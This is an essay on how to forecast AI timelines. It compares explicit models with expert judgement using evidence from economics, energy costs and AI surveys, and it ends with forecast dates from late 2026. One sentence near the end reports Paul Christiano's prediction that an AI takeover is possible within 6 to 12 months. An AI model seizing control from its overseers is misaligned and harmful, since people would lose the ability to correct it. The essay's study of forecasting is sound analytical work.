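Forecasting AI is more like predicting how a country's economy or politics will change than predicting a student's marks. In "Expert Political Judgment" (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on roughly two decades of forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They typically gave probabilities that something, such as a country's growth rate or military spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same.

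Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules, including one that assumed each country's recent trend would continue. The experts did not clearly beat such crude extrapolation in any subject area, and formal statistical models did better still. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but still did worse than the statistical models. The experts often defended failed forecasts by saying that only the timing had been wrong, but this defence does not work when the forecast is a date.

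Green and Armstrong (2015) examined whether complex forecasting methods do better than simple ones, using 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complex methods had 27% more error on average.

Green and Armstrong call a method simple if decision-makers can easily understand it, from how it represents past knowledge to how it is used in the final decision. This depends on the decision-makers as well as the equations, and other reviewers might classify some methods differently. Green and Armstrong write in Wharton Magazine that they asked researchers to check the summaries of their papers and asked other experts for evidence that complexity helps, which reduces the risk that they overlooked unfavourable studies.

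Later evidence is more favourable to complex methods. Spyros Makridakis's M4 competition (2018) tested methods on 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics. The winner combined a standard smoothing formula with a neural network. Its error was nearly 10% lower than that of the benchmark, an average of simple methods, though it had a very large number of series to learn from. Most of the entries that used only machine learning did poorly.

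A timeline model has one short series, so it has far less data to justify extra parameters. Simple extrapolation requires a history of the quantity the forecaster wants to predict. Such a history exists for AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizons, but not for AI's transformation of the world economy.

A forecaster who relies on the past still has to choose which part of it to extend. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a wider review by Armstrong, Green and Andreas Graefe, recommends conservative forecasts, meaning those consistent with everything known about the present and the past. Of 105 papers with experimental comparisons, 102 supported its guidelines, and ignoring a single guideline raised forecast error by more than 40% on average. According to the review, ignoring the guidelines should increase error most when the situation is uncertain and complex.

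That description fits AI, but the advice does not settle the forecast. A conservative forecaster could extend the recent growth of AI time horizons and predict very capable systems within a few years, or extend the long-run growth of rich economies, at a few per cent a year, and predict no transformation. The two trends cannot both continue if machines that do almost all human work would greatly speed up economic growth.

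### When adjusting a formula helps

Forecasters rarely have to choose between a formula and their own judgement, because they can adjust the formula's output. In large companies, software predicts the demand for each product, and planners routinely revise the figure if they think they have information the software lacks.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 sales forecasts with actual sales at four companies. At three of them, planners' adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

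The reasons for an adjustment help explain why its size matters. Meehl imagined an equation that accurately predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given evening. An observer who learns that he has just broken his leg should override the equation, because a broken leg is a rare and decisive fact that the equation leaves out. A planner who knows that a supermarket is about to promote a product has similar information and may reasonably raise the forecast substantially. A planner who changes a forecast from 1,000 units to 1,030 probably has no such information.

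*Forecasting in supply chain companies* (2011), another account of four companies, similarly reports that large adjustments made for important reasons tended to improve accuracy. Small adjustments often made the forecast worse and wasted managers' time. People too often think they have an exceptional reason to override a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that companies made far more adjustments than they needed to.

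Fildes and Goodwin later examined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners sometimes had useful information from sales and marketing staff, but they also adjusted forecasts because the previous one was badly wrong or they were optimistic. Their changes improved accuracy for only a little over half of the products.

Lifland's adjustment to the AI Futures Model was large and rested partly on a specific omission, the supply of training data, so it shares some features with helpful adjustments. His allowance for undiscovered mistakes is harder to compare with a broken leg, because he could not say what the mistakes were. Planners find out within weeks or months whether an adjustment worked, and can repeat the exercise for thousands of products, whereas someone who adjusts a date for transformative AI gets no such feedback before the event.

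### The cost of energy technologies

Forecasts of energy costs resemble AI timelines more closely, because they concern technological progress over several years, specialists disagree about them, and modellers make them by extending past trends. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from experts and formulas with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019.

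The experts' forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible values and how likely they think each is. The specialists can draw on anything they know, including laboratory results that have not yet affected prices. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, describes the study's database, which contains 25 sets of expert forecasts from 2007 to 2016 and 25 sets of observed data.

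**The two laws.** The formulas used only observed data. Some relied on Wright's law, which relates the cost of a technology to how much of it the world has ever produced:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here *a* sets the starting cost and *b* sets how fast it falls. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, so a $1 component costs 80 cents after one doubling and 64 cents after two.

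Other formulas relied on a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = a × e^(−ct)

Here t is time in years and c sets the rate of decline. If production doubles every two years, the two laws give the same forecast, because a 20% fall every two years equals a fall of about 10.6% a year.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production speeds up. Suppose a new subsidy makes cumulative production double every year instead. After six years, the $1 component would cost 26 cents under Wright's law and 51 cents under Moore's law. Wright's law can therefore represent the effect of a policy, but anyone using it has to forecast production as well as cost.

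An earlier, larger test, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), compared six proposed laws on data from 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially.

To compare the formulas fairly with the experts, Meng and colleagues used hindcasting, which means they ran the formulas as if from various past years and checked the forecasts against what had happened by 2019. They used four model-based methods, each of which gave a spread of possible costs.

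The researchers scored each forecast on whether the real cost fell between its 5th and 95th percentiles, which should happen nine times in ten if the forecaster has judged the uncertainty correctly. They also measured how far the median was from the real cost.

The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Some of the four models captured the real costs more often than others.

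A method can do well on the first test just by giving very wide ranges. This probably helped the models, whose ranges for costs in 2030 are generally wider than the experts'. But wider ranges do not bring a median closer to the truth, so the second test suggests that the models also had better central forecasts. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts are often seriously overconfident, giving ranges so narrow that real values fall outside them too often.

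The result still rests on a small sample. If models and experts were equally good, the models would have the closer median for at least five of six technologies about 11% of the time by chance, and one side or the other would do so about 22% of the time. Both figures assume that the six results are independent, but they are not, because the same policies and markets affected several technologies at once. CMCC reports that the researchers themselves warn that their study does not show models to be better in all or even most cases. The study also covers at most ten years, less than many AI forecasts do.

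For five of the six technologies, both the experts and the models overestimated 2019 costs. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A model that extends a past trend does not account for such a change, and the experts underestimated it too.

Averaging the two kinds of forecast would not have removed the error, because both were too high. Agreement between a model and a group of experts is also weaker evidence than it appears when both rely on the same past, because both can err in the same direction. This applies to AI forecasting when a timeline model and a survey arrive at similar dates.

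*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power costs also fell far faster between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. In 2020, experts forecast mid-century costs about half as high as those predicted in 2015.

Researchers can score forecasts only for technologies with a long enough record of costs, and these tend to be the ones that survived and spread, so the results don't show that forecasts of technology are always too slow. Gambhir (2021) lists ways a learning curve can fail, including shortages of materials and physical limits on efficiency. The rate of learning may also change as a technology matures. Shortages of chips, power or data could similarly slow AI.

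Wright's and Moore's laws need data on past costs, which new technologies lack, so expert opinion is often the only source. Researchers can still choose what to ask the experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which specialists rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it has to be customised for each site. The researchers then look up how quickly the costs of similar technologies have fallen.

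In tests of this method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, between 83% and 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. The experts described the technology and the formula turned their description into a forecast, which is the division of labour Dawes recommended.

Timeline modellers have historical data for some of their inputs, such as the price of compute and the growth of time horizons. The energy results are a good reason to extrapolate these quantities instead of asking experts to guess them. The results offer much less guidance on the threshold, because predicting the cost of a solar panel doesn't require deciding what cost would transform the electricity supply.

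### How error grows with the horizon

The energy comparison stopped at ten years, and extrapolation gets less accurate further ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data from 53 technologies to work out how much accuracy declines. They modelled the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus an unpredictable shock.

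A forecaster who extends the trend for τ years makes two kinds of error. The shocks of the coming years add up, and if they are independent, their total variance is K²τ, where K is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The forecaster also has the drift slightly wrong, because she estimated it from only m years of data. The variance of that estimate is K²/m. An error in the yearly drift repeats every year, so after τ years it has contributed K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives:

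variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term matters more at short range. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, the second term is larger and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the number of years. If K is 0.15, so that a cost typically strays from its trend by about 15% in a year, a typical error (one standard deviation) is:

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 years of data | Trend estimated from 30 years of data |
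|---|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 1.2 | A factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | A factor of 1.6 | A factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | A factor of 2.3 | A factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | A factor of 4.5 | A factor of 2.4 |

These figures are somewhat too small for real technologies, because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this correlation between shocks, which makes distant forecasts less certain.

If a forecaster is predicting when a technology will become cheap enough for some purpose, an error in the estimated cost produces an error in the date. If costs fall 10% a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by 6.6 years.

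For METR's time horizons, which double within months, the bigger worry is the short record. The fastest doubling time came from about two years of data, but it implied that a horizon of ten work-years was 2.5 years away, a longer period than the data covered. If time horizons behave like the costs in this model, uncertainty about the trend would already contribute more to the forecast error than future surprises.

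Farmer and Lafond had data on many technologies, so they could test their formula by making forecasts from many past dates and comparing them with what followed. After rescaling, the errors from different technologies fell on the same curve, so someone forecasting a new technology can use the earlier errors to estimate how large theirs will usually be. Modellers could apply this method to forecasts of the price of compute, although a random walk with a steady drift does not allow for a permanent change in the trend. They cannot do the same for the threshold for transformative AI, because there are no earlier transformative AIs to show how far such estimates are usually wrong.

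### Breaking an estimate into parts

Every explicit timeline model divides a hard question into smaller ones, which psychologists call decomposition. Researchers have also tested whether this helps. For example, instead of guessing how many litres of paint a country's households buy each year, someone could estimate the number of households, the share that paint a room in a given year and the litres each of those uses, then multiply.

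In "Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?" (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong studied decomposition, which means breaking a question into parts that are easier to estimate. They expected it to help only when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about. In two earlier studies, decomposition had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but not on six others. New experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems, gave the same result. Decomposing a question about a more ordinary quantity often made the answer worse.

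As with the growth rate in a timeline model, splitting a quantity helps only if people know the parts well enough. Suppose people who guess a total directly are typically wrong by a factor of ten, while their estimates of three parts that multiply to give it are each wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3, which is better than the direct guess. But if people could already guess the total to within a factor of two, splitting it would make the estimate worse. Splitting also doesn't help when direct guesses are wrong by a factor of ten if each part is wrong by a factor of four, because the product is then wrong by a factor of about 11.

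Cotra used decomposition to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, which seems a suitable method because the quantity is certainly extreme and uncertain. But the people in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments could draw on everyday knowledge of the parts, and the experimenters could look up the right answer afterwards. Cotra could place one of her parts, the effective horizon length, only within a factor of about 100 million. Her readers could see from the decomposition where the uncertainty was, but it could not provide the knowledge of the parts that makes multiplying several estimates better than making a single guess.

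## Models and unaided judgement on the date of transformative AI

In January 2023, Epoch AI compared five explicit models with five judgement-based forecasts of when transformative or general AI would arrive. The models' combined median was 2089, 44 years later than the combined median of 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
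| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Models combined** | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
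| Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Judgement combined** | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

The phase-transition model is based on how often the world economy has moved to a much better mode of production and how much it grew between those moves. The insights model estimates what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made and assumes the rest will come at a steady rate.

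Most of the 44 years comes from disagreement among the models. Cotra's median is only seven years later than the combined judgement, while three of the other models have medians after 2100. Those three rely on broad historical patterns and take little account of how fast AI has improved recently. The five judgement medians all fall between 2039 and 2060.

### Weights and averaging rules

Eight Epoch AI staff members chose the weights. For each model, they estimated how likely its assumptions were to be essentially accurate. For each judgement-based forecast, they estimated how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated, meaning that events the forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

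They disagreed most about Cotra's model, which received 83% of one person's weight and 14% of another's. The weights of the person who trusted it most, applied to the probabilities in the table, give a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 69% by 2100. The weights of the person who trusted it least give 16% and 33%, which would put the models' median after 2100. The judgement-based forecasts are so alike that all eight sets of weights give between 54% and 59% by 2050.

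Epoch AI also averaged the two groups differently, using an ordinary weighted average of probabilities for the models and the geometric mean of the odds for judgement. The geometric mean of the odds gives much more influence to a forecaster who is nearly certain. If one forecast gives a 1% chance and another gives 50%, their ordinary average is 25.5%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of those is about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance.

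The ordinary average makes sense for models if each weight is the probability that a model's assumptions are true. Epoch AI thought the odds rule was better for pooling the forecasts of people who had already weighed everything they knew. For the years in the table, the weights matter more than the rule, although Epoch AI warned that the combined dates were even more sensitive to the rule than to the weights. Using the odds rule for the models as well lowers their combined probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 29% to 24% and leaves their probability by 2100 at 51%. (Epoch AI's own combined figures differ slightly because it fitted smooth curves to the forecasts first.) Using the ordinary average for the judgement-based forecasts leaves their probability by 2050 at 57%, so the different rules do not explain the gap between models and judgement.

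A better explanation is that the forecasters had read the models and trusted some more than others. Samotsvety moved its forecast considerably earlier around the time of the review, largely because its members had shifted from base-rate models towards models that extrapolate the inputs to AI. The comparison is therefore partly between the weights Epoch AI gave the models and the weights the forecasters gave them in their heads.

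The combined forecasts can first be tested at the end of 2030, but the test will be weak. Judgement gives a 25% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then, and the models give 8%. Its arrival would therefore be about three times as likely under judgement as under the models, while its absence would be about 1.2 times as likely under the models as under judgement (92% against 75%).

### How consistent the survey answers are

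Unaided judgement has no stated rules to inspect, but researchers can check whether people give consistent answers. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Each survey asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

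| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 figure for labour comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a wait of 122 years. The two dates are hard to reconcile, yet the gap has appeared in every survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) could not explain it but suggested several contributing causes. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the labour question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then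 named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about that job may have led them to give later dates.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for its chance within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. People who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the difference comes from the question. The researchers did not know which form was more accurate and gave them equal weight, so the published date of 2047 combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

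The method of combining the answers also changes the date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the surveys, reports that using the median of the respondents' forecasts instead of the average has a large effect on the result, though its author had very low confidence that the median would be an improvement. A survey date therefore depends on analytical choices, much as a model's date does.

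Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Their expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of those dates moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left less room for change. Even so, they revised their general view of AI far more than their view of its near-term abilities.

AI Impacts published the results of its latest survey in September 2026 but collected the responses in December 2024. The 2042 figure therefore predates METR's first time-horizon paper, AI 2027 and almost everything else that has since changed other forecasts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, reports that 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies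 now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. Selection could also bias the result in the opposite direction, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Even specialist forecasting groups can misreport what a forecast means. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In 2025 it reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. But it had asked them what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone could be certain that the scenario would not happen and still expect 23% of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its report after critics noticed the error.

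A small poll suggests that forecasters may disagree about whether a milestone has been reached even after it arrives, and so about which forecasts were right. In the Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24.3% expected it within two years, while just over half of all respondents thought it still required a fundamental breakthrough.

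### Forecasts of results that have arrived

Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue are easier to check. The AI Futures Project collected predictions for 2025 and compared the median answers with what happened. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030.

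Forecasters' success in predicting benchmark scores gives only limited support to their date for transformative AI. They can predict next year's score by extending the trend, without knowing what score AI must reach before it can do everything. Their error in predicting revenue may matter more, since revenue reflects how useful customers find AI in practice.

The fairest comparison of the two methods would score people's forecasts and those of a simple extrapolation rule on the same questions. A question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* allows a rough version of this. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours. The institute asked how long the best horizon would be by the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours.

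Extending METR's trends takes one line of arithmetic. The year ends 255 days after 20 April, so at a doubling time of 131 days the horizon doubles 1.95 times and reaches 5.8 hours.

| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since 2024 (89 days) | 10.9 hours | November 2026 |
| METR's trend since 2023 (131 days) | 5.8 hours | March 2027 |
| METR's trend since 2019 (196 days) | 3.7 hours | August 2027 |
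| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public, median | 3 hours | 2037 |

All three groups expected slower growth than even METR's slowest trend. The calculation probably understates the gap, because the system with the 1.5-hour horizon came out before the survey opened, and a trend line starting at its release date would be higher by December. However, METR measured these doubling times for 50% horizons, and 80% horizons may grow at a different pace.

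The experts' median forecasts also do not fit together well. They expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within nine months, but expected the increase from 3.4 to 8 hours, also about 1.2 doublings, to take at least three years. They may have expected a sudden slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing their answers. A model would have made the conflict obvious, because it calculates both forecasts from the same growth rate.

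The end-of-year question has not closed yet, but The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about one work-week gives a rough idea of the likely result. If that is a 50% horizon, and the success curve is as shallow as the one METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be about four hours. That is slightly above every group's median and close to METR's slowest trend, but well below the two faster trends.

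Respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI would need 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. That forecast already looks slow. By 2026 an automated system had generated ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But workshops have a lower bar than the conferences that host them, so AI may still be some way from producing a high-quality paper.

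### The grading of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. In the summer of 2026 they estimated that AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

They counted the early-2026 chapter on the automation of coding as a success. The scenario also put the leading Chinese company about six months behind the leading American one, close to the four months they estimated from a capability index. The chapter for mid-2026 was much less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merged the country's AI projects and made AI chips a top priority, but neither seemed to have happened. The leading American company in the chapter also had better security than Anthropic or OpenAI had in reality. They said the largest error was in predicting how much public attention AI would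 get.

Grading AI 2027's predictions is useful because few forecasters write down enough detail to grade. But the people who made the predictions also chose the measures, and they dropped some older ones from the latest assessment, including benchmark predictions for mid-2025. AI 2027 was also never meant as a list of the most likely outcomes. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a trade-off between plausibility and detail, since each added detail makes a story less likely to be exactly right.

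Kokotajlo used the grade to calculate that the Automated Coder will arrive in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. This forecast assumes that the ratio will hold, but a scenario can look nearly on time during its slow early years and fall well behind later. Most of this scenario's acceleration was still to come and depended on AI speeding up AI research. That speed-up was the furthest behind schedule of all the measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

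The grade also can't show whether the explicit models behind AI 2027 beat judgement, because the scenario combines the two. Kokotajlo's earlier "What 2026 Looks Like" is a purer case of judgement, since it was mostly intuitive. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that verdict, had worked on AI 2027, and he judged the narrative already knowing the outcomes, without scoring it against other forecasts from 2021. Readers also know about the piece because it did well, so it shows that one person's intuition can be good but not how often intuition is.

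### The early extrapolations of compute

AI Futures' "best guess" is that trend extrapolation has a better track record than intuition alone. Part of its evidence is the predictions of three people who compared the growth of computing power with the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. AI Futures considers these predictions surprisingly good compared with what the three men's contemporaries would probably have said.

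Moravec's first forecast was wrong by at least 16 years. His second moved the date by 30 years, and the two together span most of the dates that forecasters now discuss, so one of them was likely to look accurate. The forecasts by Kurzweil and Legg can't be judged right or wrong until the end of the decade. So far they agree with other people's forecasts, but some of those use a later version of the same method.

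Hindsight also affects which names people remember. Suppose that around the year 2000, twenty people published dates for AGI, and each had a one-in-ten chance of choosing one that would look good in 2026. The chance that at least one would now seem farsighted is 88%, even if nobody had any skill. The claim about what contemporaries "would probably have said" is a guess, and supporting it would require a list of their actual predictions, compiled without regard to how they turned out.

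In their favour, Kurzweil and Legg gave a reason for their dates, and computing power did keep growing and drive AI progress. Their forecasts were also far from the consensus of specialists. If AGI does arrive by 2030, they will have been about 30 years closer than the median of the survey AI Impacts conducted in 2016, some 16 years later. That would be a success for extrapolation, but the sample is very small and includes Moravec's missed forecast of 2010.

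### A new way to date the Automated Coder

The authors of the AI Futures Model have since added two routes to the Automated Coder that do not depend on time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the speed-up for programmers that Kokotajlo had wanted to use all along. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extend the uplift minus 1:

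wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. After subtracting 1 from each uplift, the ratio is 19, or 4.2 doublings, which gives a wait of 21 months and a date in spring 2028.

This avoids the argument over infinite time horizons but depends on the uplift from AI, which is hard to measure. METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 but thought this too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4 in an April survey, but people may overrate how much a tool helps them. The wait is 33 months with an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months with an uplift of 4.

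Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him about the same date, since he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose all of the inputs himself. He and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before settling on his own numbers.

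### Dates at the end of 2026

Forecast dates for the Automated Coder moved earlier during the year. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland moved his to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Their co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

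These dates stand beside others for different milestones:

| Source | Made | Milestone and conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*, median parameters | Cited December 2025 | AGI | 2034 |
| Davidson's takeoff model, updated | Cited December 2025 | AGI | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo, using the AI Futures Model | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, using the AI Futures Model | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
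| Halstead, using the AI Futures Model | Summer 2026 | Automated Coder, if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 |
| Trend extrapolations | September 2026 | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, combined | December 2025 | AGI, under several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
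| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI, if science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |

The experts' forecast of 2030 and Kokotajlo's of mid-2028 disagree by much more than the gap between the dates, because the experts were forecasting an easier milestone. Their date is for an AI that usually completes eight-hour tasks, which might arrive years before one that can replace a company's programmers, the milestone Kokotajlo forecast. Halstead and his co-authors decided in 2026 to forecast what would happen without government intervention or other deliberate slowdowns, so a pause in AI development could delay the milestone they forecast without proving them wrong.

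In November, in response to METR's report on its 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again, and Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon, with an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagreed with the AI Futures Project about when AI would be able to fully automate AI research. He put the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if no AI came close by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down.

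The companies' own figures point the same way but are hard to turn into a date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic was merging in November. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. AI can write nearly all the code without making research ten times faster if people spend their time checking that code or if research waits on experiments.

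### How far each approach has moved

Since Epoch AI's review, the order of the dates given by models and by judgement has partly reversed. In 2023, Cotra's model gave a later date than the combined judgement. Today, models that extrapolate compute or benchmarks mostly give dates between 2028 and 2034, while the broadest survey of researchers gives 2042. Forecasts from base-rate models have hardly changed, because a few more years without AGI affect them very little.

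Davidson's model gave a date about a decade earlier after a later analyst updated its growth rates and compute requirement. Cotra's model gave a late date largely because of one growth rate. During 2025, AI Futures' forecast for the superhuman coder shifted later by about five years, mostly because of corrections to the model's structure. In each case, a reader can identify the part of the model responsible and dispute it.

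The surveys' median date for HLMI has moved earlier every time: by one year between 2016 and 2022, by 13 years in 2023 and by five in 2024. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, three in a row towards earlier dates would happen one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that researchers adjust too slowly. The obvious explanation for the 13-year move is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came before it. But nobody can trace the change to an input, because the median combines private judgements with no stated inputs, and different people answered each time.

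Metaculus users' forecasts have also moved earlier, from 2039 in October 2022 to 2030 three years later, though the 2030 figure combines Metaculus with Manifold. Some of the shift may come from the change of question.

Zvi complained that many people who shortened their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. A modeller can update an explicit model on the day a new figure appears, but will enter that figure only if they believe it. Kokotajlo, for example, entered an uplift of 2 when Anthropic's staff reported 4.
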